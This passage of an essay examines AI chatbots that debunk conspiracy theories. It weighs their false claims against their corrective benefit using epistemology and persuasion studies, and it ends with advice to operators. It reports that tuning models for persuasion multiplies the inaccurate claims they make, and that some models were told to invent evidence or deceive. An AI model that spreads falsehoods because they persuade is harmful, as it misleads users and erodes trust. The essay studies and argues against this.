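Berker limits the objection to individual beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes theories that evaluate beliefs from those that evaluate practices and methods, and it places Goldman's work on institutions in the second group. Goldman compared two kinds of legal system by how often each leads judges or jurors to the truth. One system can be more accurate on average even though it sometimes convicts an innocent person, but its average accuracy is no reason to believe that person is guilty.

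Similarly, a chatbot's net score can help an operator choose which of two versions to release, but it can't justify a user's belief about the steel. Operators have to make that choice even though some philosophers doubt that comparing practices belongs in the theory of knowledge.

The objection about separate persons still applies. People who never believed a conspiracy theory can pick up the AI's errors without getting the main benefit, and another user's improvement does not make up for their loss. The average effect could be positive even if there are many such people, so researchers should also report what share of users end up less accurate than they would have been without the conversation.

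A net gain also doesn't excuse errors the AI could have avoided. The scientist in Berker's example can't get the grant without the false belief, but a debunker can usually make its case without giving a wrong temperature for the steel. A positive score shows that the conversation was better than no conversation, but the same conversation without the error would have been better still.

### True conclusions held for false reasons

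Sometimes an error in the correction persuades the person, as when someone is convinced of the moon landings by the false claim about rovers. A score based only on whether the person now believes the truth about the landings would count that correction as a complete success.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* traces the question of what is missing back to Plato's *Meno*, which asks why knowledge is better than true opinion. A traveller with only a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get there as surely as one who knows the way. Socrates answers that true opinions tend to run away unless reasons tie them down.

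If truth is the only thing that matters, it is hard to see what a reliable source adds to a belief that is already true, just as a good cup of coffee tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. Pritchard, in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, discusses this as a problem for Goldman's reliabilism. *Pritchard's Case for Veritism* responds that knowledge and justified belief seem valuable for their own sake, as well as for helping us reach the truth. If so, a study should record people's reasons as well as their conclusions.

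Many philosophers would say that a true belief isn't knowledge if it rests mainly on a falsehood. A person with such a belief also understands less. For example, someone who thinks only astronauts could have placed the reflectors on the Moon can't make sense of the Soviet ones, and may draw wrong conclusions about other uncrewed missions.

How much of the correction survives when the person discovers the mistake depends on what else supports it. Suppose someone starts out 80% sure of the moon-landing hoax, which is odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. The AI gives three independent arguments, each of which halves the odds, leaving them at 1 to 2, or 33%. If one argument turns out to be false and the person discards only that one, credence in the hoax rises to 50%. If one false argument had done all the work, it would return to 80%. The same would happen if the mistake made the person dismiss everything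 else the AI had said. (These figures are illustrative.)

*The Corrections Dilemma*, a 2023 paper by Freitag and colleagues, found in experiments that when news outlets corrected their stories, readers' beliefs became more accurate but readers trusted the outlet less. People are less likely to react to an error if nobody points it out, as Jones and colleagues found with an AI that was repeatedly wrong.

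People may also keep a conclusion after giving up their reason for it, just as people in the warehouse-fire experiment still relied on an explanation after it was retracted. Someone who learns the truth about the rovers might therefore still accept the moon landings without being able to say why.

To see how often people give up a misconception for a false reason, researchers could ask participants for the main reason they changed their minds and then fact-check it. They could also ask how sure participants would be of their new belief if that reason turned out to be wrong. People may not know what persuaded them, so the answers would be only a rough guide. Even so, a correction that rests on a false reason should not count as much as one that rests on a true reason.

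### What users have agreed to

Someone who describes a conspiracy theory to DebunkBot has agreed to hear arguments against it. Whether they have also accepted the risk of new errors depends on what they know about that risk. They learn very little from a notice that AI can make mistakes. An operator could tell them that the estimates for GPT-4o suggest between one in seven and two in five debunking conversations contain a false claim. Surgery patients also accept risks, but only after someone has explained them, and their consent doesn't excuse a careless surgeon.

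Being honest about the AI's purpose does not necessarily make its correction much less effective. In *Just the Facts*, warning participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the correction.

People who receive a correction they didn't ask for haven't agreed to it. Philosophers use the term *epistemic paternalism* for interfering with someone's access to information, without consulting them, to make their beliefs more accurate. A judge does something similar by keeping jurors from hearing evidence that might mislead them. An AI would do this if it left out the 1979 congressional finding about Kennedy's assassination because the user might make too much of it.

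Defenders of leaving out misleading details can argue that people often weigh evidence badly and that conspiracy theorists already mislead them with selected evidence, so omitting such a detail may leave them better informed. Critics reply that this takes away people's chance to judge for themselves, and that whoever selects the evidence may be wrong about what is misleading. Jurors know that courts have rules of evidence, but a chatbot's user may not know that it has left anything out. Under Goldman's approach, such restrictions must be shown to help. He has argued that, on balance, civil-law courts serve the truth better than common-law courts, which have many rules for excluding evidence.

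Deliberately using a false argument because it is persuasive is harder to defend. It could be the right choice if we counted only the immediate gain in accuracy. If a made-up story persuaded more parents to vaccinate their children than the real evidence did, the benefit could be large.

But a person who asks for a correction has accepted the risk of mistakes, not of deception. A false argument also gives people no protection when the operator is wrong about the focal belief, and more than a quarter of the theories in *Just the Facts* were not clearly false. If users learned that an AI lied whenever it judged a lie useful, they would have less reason to believe it when it told the truth. So someone who judges practices by their long-term effect on accuracy can also object to the lie.

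Some errors fall between an accident and a lie. An operator who knows that about 4% of an AI's claims are false, but not which ones, is taking a risk that users can accept if they know about it. But if the operator finds a specific error that keeps coming back, such as GPT-5's wrong height for a shrunken Mount Everest, and leaves it in place because it persuades people, the operator is using a false argument on purpose, even if the AI first produced it by accident.

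## Reducing errors without weakening the correction

Tuning an AI to be as persuasive as possible tends to make it less accurate, so an operator can end up with false arguments without choosing any of them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) documented this in three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Nineteen language models tried to persuade participants of assigned positions on political issues. Software extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and rated 19% of them inaccurate.

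The researchers randomly gave each AI one of eight sets of instructions. The most effective set told the AI to present plenty of facts and evidence, which changed people's views 27% more than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. But with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, this instruction cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The model also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, so a typical user would have seen more than nine false claims instead of about two.

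Training for persuasion had a similar effect. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the person most, and the chatbot sent that one. With open-weight models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 2.2. Hackenburg and colleagues also identified the combinations of model, training and instructions that persuaded people most. Conversations using these combinations averaged 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions, which works out to about seven times as many inaccurate claims per conversation.

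### Whether the false claims do the persuading

The evidence suggests that the falsehoods are a by-product and don't themselves persuade people, so removing them probably wouldn't weaken the correction. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts. Across all conditions, making more inaccurate claims was not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

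One likely explanation is that a model pushed to supply more facts runs out of those it can state reliably and adds details it is more likely to get wrong. The extra claims help persuade people, but some of them are false.

The test with made-up information is weak on its own because it changed accuracy so little. Accuracy differed more when Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue against conspiracy theories. Without safeguards, 11.8% of its claims were false, compared with 4.5% with safeguards. Belief in the theories fell by about the same amount in both cases, 12.1 points without safeguards and 12.9 with them. However, these figures come from separate studies, and the model with safeguards wrote about 50% more, which may have partly made up for its using fewer persuasive falsehoods.

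In other ways, political persuasion may be a poor guide to debunking. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants rated their agreement with policy positions, which facts alone can't settle. The AI had to defend whichever position it was given, so it may sometimes have had to overstate weak evidence, whereas a debunker usually has most of the evidence on its side. That could be why debunkers make fewer false claims, although the studies also used different checkers and cut-offs. Only about 40% of the political effect remained after a month, while the 2024 debunking effect had not detectably faded after two months.

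### Telling the AI to be truthful

The cheapest remedy is the truth constraint that Costello and colleagues gave the standard GPT-4o in place of permission to invent evidence.

| Result with standard GPT-4o | Invention permitted | Truth constraint |
|---|---|---|
| False claims when debunking | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Fall in belief after debunking | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |
| False claims when promoting a conspiracy theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
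| Rise in belief after promoting a conspiracy theory | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |

The constraint worked well against an AI instructed to mislead. Part of the benefit came from the model not following its instructions. In about 15% of those conversations, it failed to argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it.

For debunking, the drop from 4.5% to 4.0% could be chance. Each version made roughly 5,000 checked claims in its debunking conversations, but reliably distinguishing these rates would take about 25,000 per version, even if errors were independent. We should also expect a small effect if most of the remaining errors are mistakes rather than fabrications. An instruction not to invent evidence can reduce fabrication, but it doesn't help a model identify a wrong date.

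An imperfect checker could, however, make an improvement look smaller than it is. If the share of claims flagged by the illustrative checker from earlier fell from 4.5% to 4.0%, the actual share of false claims would fall from about 1.9% to about 1.3%, a reduction of a third.

The constraint's effect on the correction is uncertain too. Belief fell by 1.9 points less with the constraint, and the published intervals imply a 95% range from about 5 points less to 1 point more. Participants in the truth-constrained study were also about 11 years younger on average, so the constraint may not explain the difference. Operators should still use it because it is free and gives some protection when the user's theory is true and the AI might otherwise invent evidence against it.

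### Making fewer claims

In one variant of Costello and colleagues' *Just the Facts*, GPT-4 was told to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. Conversations shrank from 1,226 words to 588, and from 26.2 claims to 17.7. The model mostly cut friendly remarks and attempts to find common ground, and kept most of its evidence. Belief fell by 13.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the baseline.

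The apparent advantage of short replies could be due to chance, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points. But short replies are unlikely to be much less effective than long ones, since the 95% interval ran from 1.5 points less effective to 6.9 points more effective.

The researchers did not check the claims' accuracy, so the short replies may not contain fewer errors. With this reduction in claims, the number of errors would fall as long as the error rate rose by less than 48%, for example from 4% to no more than 5.9%. Some rise is plausible because the short replies contained about 3.0 claims per hundred words instead of 2.1, which left less room for qualifications. For example, "the air in the burning towers reached 1,000°C, but the steel was cooler" could easily become "the steel reached 1,000°C".

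Short replies may also help people notice some errors. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* that learners were better at detecting errors with faulty logic when a teaching chatbot was less wordy. But the learners did not consult other sources more often, so brevity probably does little to help people notice a wrong date or temperature.

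Cutting an AI's output too much can make it less persuasive. When researchers limited an AI's output in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its persuasiveness fell to the level of the human experts.

Debunking seems to depend less on the number of claims than the persuasion Hackenburg and colleagues studied. They estimated that each additional claim was associated with 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. At that rate, the cut in claims in *Just the Facts* would have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points, which is outside the interval for the short replies. Perhaps a conspiracy believer needs good answers to a few specific reasons for believing, and further facts add little. The comparison is rough because the studies counted claims differently. An operator could still reasonably cut claims by a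 third, but should test a cut of two-thirds before relying on it.

Operators could go further and replace the conversation with one tailored message. In *Just the Facts*, this kept an estimated 79% of the effect (interval 58% to 101%), so the loss could be anything from nothing to about two-fifths. The comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 4.6 points. Some effect is probably lost, because a single 200-word message in the political experiments had only about two-thirds to 70% of the effect of a conversation.

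When a correction is a single message, software can check all of it before the user sees it, and the user can't draw the AI into elaborating on a mistake. An operator could send the checked message first and then offer to answer questions, so people with remaining doubts can still have a conversation.

### Correcting the AI's mistakes afterwards

Some errors will reach users, and an operator might worry that admitting them would make users reject the whole correction. The fourth study by Costello and colleagues is encouraging. People who had heard the case against a theory then had a corrective conversation with GPT-4o, and the fall in their belief persisted.

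The researchers asked again about the conspiracy theory but not about the false claims, so we don't know whether people stopped believing those claims. GPT-4o may also have repeated the case against the theory while correcting the details, which would have helped keep belief in the theory low. All the participants started out unsure, and a committed believer might react more strongly to hearing that the debunker had made mistakes.

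An automated correction can also retract true claims. If 1.3% of claims are false and the second AI is as accurate as the illustrative checker, it will retract about three true claims for every false one it corrects. *Beyond Detection* (2025) tested a system that retrieves evidence and has several AI agents debate it before giving a verdict. When the verdict was right, the system's explanations were as effective as expert fact-checks. When the system wrongly labelled a true claim false, people believed the claim less, and the explanation could undermine a human fact-check that appeared beside it.

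A person should therefore confirm each error before the operator retracts it. This makes a follow-up message a few days later more practical than an immediate second conversation, as long as the operator can contact users and the error does no harm in the meantime.

### Supplying facts about recent events

A language model's training data doesn't cover events after its cutoff date, and early reports about those events are often wrong. CBS News found 10 posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect in Charlie Kirk's killing before officials had released the suspect's name. Grok eventually acknowledged the mistake, but posts with the wrong person's name and face were already circulating.

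For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, the researchers put a fact base in the AI's instructions, drawing on reports from major news organizations. It covered confirmed facts, rumours that investigators or journalists had disproved, and open questions such as the gunman's motive. Marking the open questions is meant to keep the AI from sounding certain about them. In the experiment on the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, the fact base was the AI's only source on the event. In the Kirk experiment, the AI could also search the web, but only to verify facts.

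In both experiments, belief in the participant's own theory fell by about 7 points more after the debunking conversation than after an unrelated chat. A third group read a fixed list of 15 fact-checked points with sources. The conversation outperformed the list by 5.6 points in the Trump experiment and 6.5 in the Kirk experiment, so the list lowered belief by only about 1 point more than the unrelated chat did. Replacing the AI with a human-checked page would therefore prevent most errors but lose most of the benefit, at least if the page doesn't address the reader's own reasons.

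The Trump experiment suggests that an AI can also avoid errors by admitting how little is known, since it then has fewer chances to get a detail wrong. Little was known about the gunman, and the AI relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories. It more often urged caution, asked questions and pointed people to credible sources. The researchers didn't vary these strategies at random, however, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 7-point fall.

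They also didn't compare the AI with and without the fact base, or report how many of the AI's individual claims were false. Gemini told 34 people that Kirk had not been murdered, even though the fact base described the shooting and his death. Only 7 of the 34 believed a conspiracy theory about the killing. The others had given the AI no conspiracy theory to dispute, so it may have treated the murder itself as the misinformation it was supposed to debunk. If so, operators should tell the AI to agree with users whose account is correct.

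### Expressing uncertainty and warning users

Li and colleagues also tested a teaching chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its incorrect answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. The researchers conclude that chatbots need more credible signals of uncertainty.

An AI that hedges everything doesn't help people tell its errors from its facts. Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of its claims are false. If it hedges them all, it casts doubt on 24 true claims for every false one. If it hedges only the 10% it is least sure of, and those include half the errors, it casts doubt on 4 true claims for every false one. Leaving out the doubtful details might be better still, since an argument that the moon landings happened rarely depends on an exact date.

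Selective hedging may not weaken the correction much. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, detailed replies in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most.

General warnings carry a greater risk of weakening the correction. Orchinik and Rand tested them on 3,208 Americans who discussed politics with an AI in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). The warning explained that chatbots can sound confident while making honest mistakes, and that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate people. Warnings cut the AI's effect by 48% (interval 37% to 60%) and did not detectably reduce trust in AI in general. Adding which side the AI would argue for made no significant difference.

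Halving the effect is good protection against manipulation, but it would be a serious drawback when debunking a misconception. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also reports that a chatbot became less persuasive when researchers disclosed its persuasive intent. In *Just the Facts*, a similar disclosure weakened the correction by an estimated 1.8 points, but the interval ran from 6.1 points weaker to 2.5 points stronger. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the disclosure halved the effect.

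Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs, and call for research on how to resist manipulation while keeping the benefits of accurate AI. For a debunker, a warning needs to lower belief in its false side claims more than in its true ones. If it lowers both equally, it will probably do more harm than good, because the true claims are far more numerous, as in the earlier worked example. An operator may still owe it to users to disclose what the AI is for, even if doing so doesn't reduce errors.

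### What an operator should do first

It makes sense to start with measures that keep errors out of the replies, and to rely on users' caution only as a last resort. The sample sizes below are based on 80% power.

1. Stop selecting for persuasion alone. Add a truth constraint, then compare models and instructions by the number of false claims per conversation that human reviewers confirm. Detecting a fall from 4% to 2% would take about 190 conversations per version, assuming 12 claims each and enough clustering to halve the effective sample.
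2. Shorten the replies, or send one message and offer to answer questions. Count the false claims again in case the error rate has risen, and randomly assign users to the long or short version to compare the fall in focal belief. Ruling out a loss of more than 3 points would take about 750 people per version if changes in belief vary as much as they did in *Just the Facts*.
3. Supply checked facts for common theories and recent events, and add a correction for any error that keeps coming back. Give the AI the same opening messages with and without these facts, including some from people who hold no misconception, and compare the number of false claims.
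4. Check each reply before the user sees it, and remove or hedge doubtful details. Count how many true claims the software removes or hedges for each false one, and test whether the correction still works.
5. Send users a specific correction when a person has confirmed an error. For harmless errors, randomly choose who gets it at once and who gets it after a follow-up test. At that test, ask everyone about the false claim, related true claims and the focal belief.
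6. Add a general warning only if a randomized test shows that it improves accuracy overall. Belief in the false side claims has to fall by enough to outweigh any loss of belief in the true ones and any weakening of the correction.
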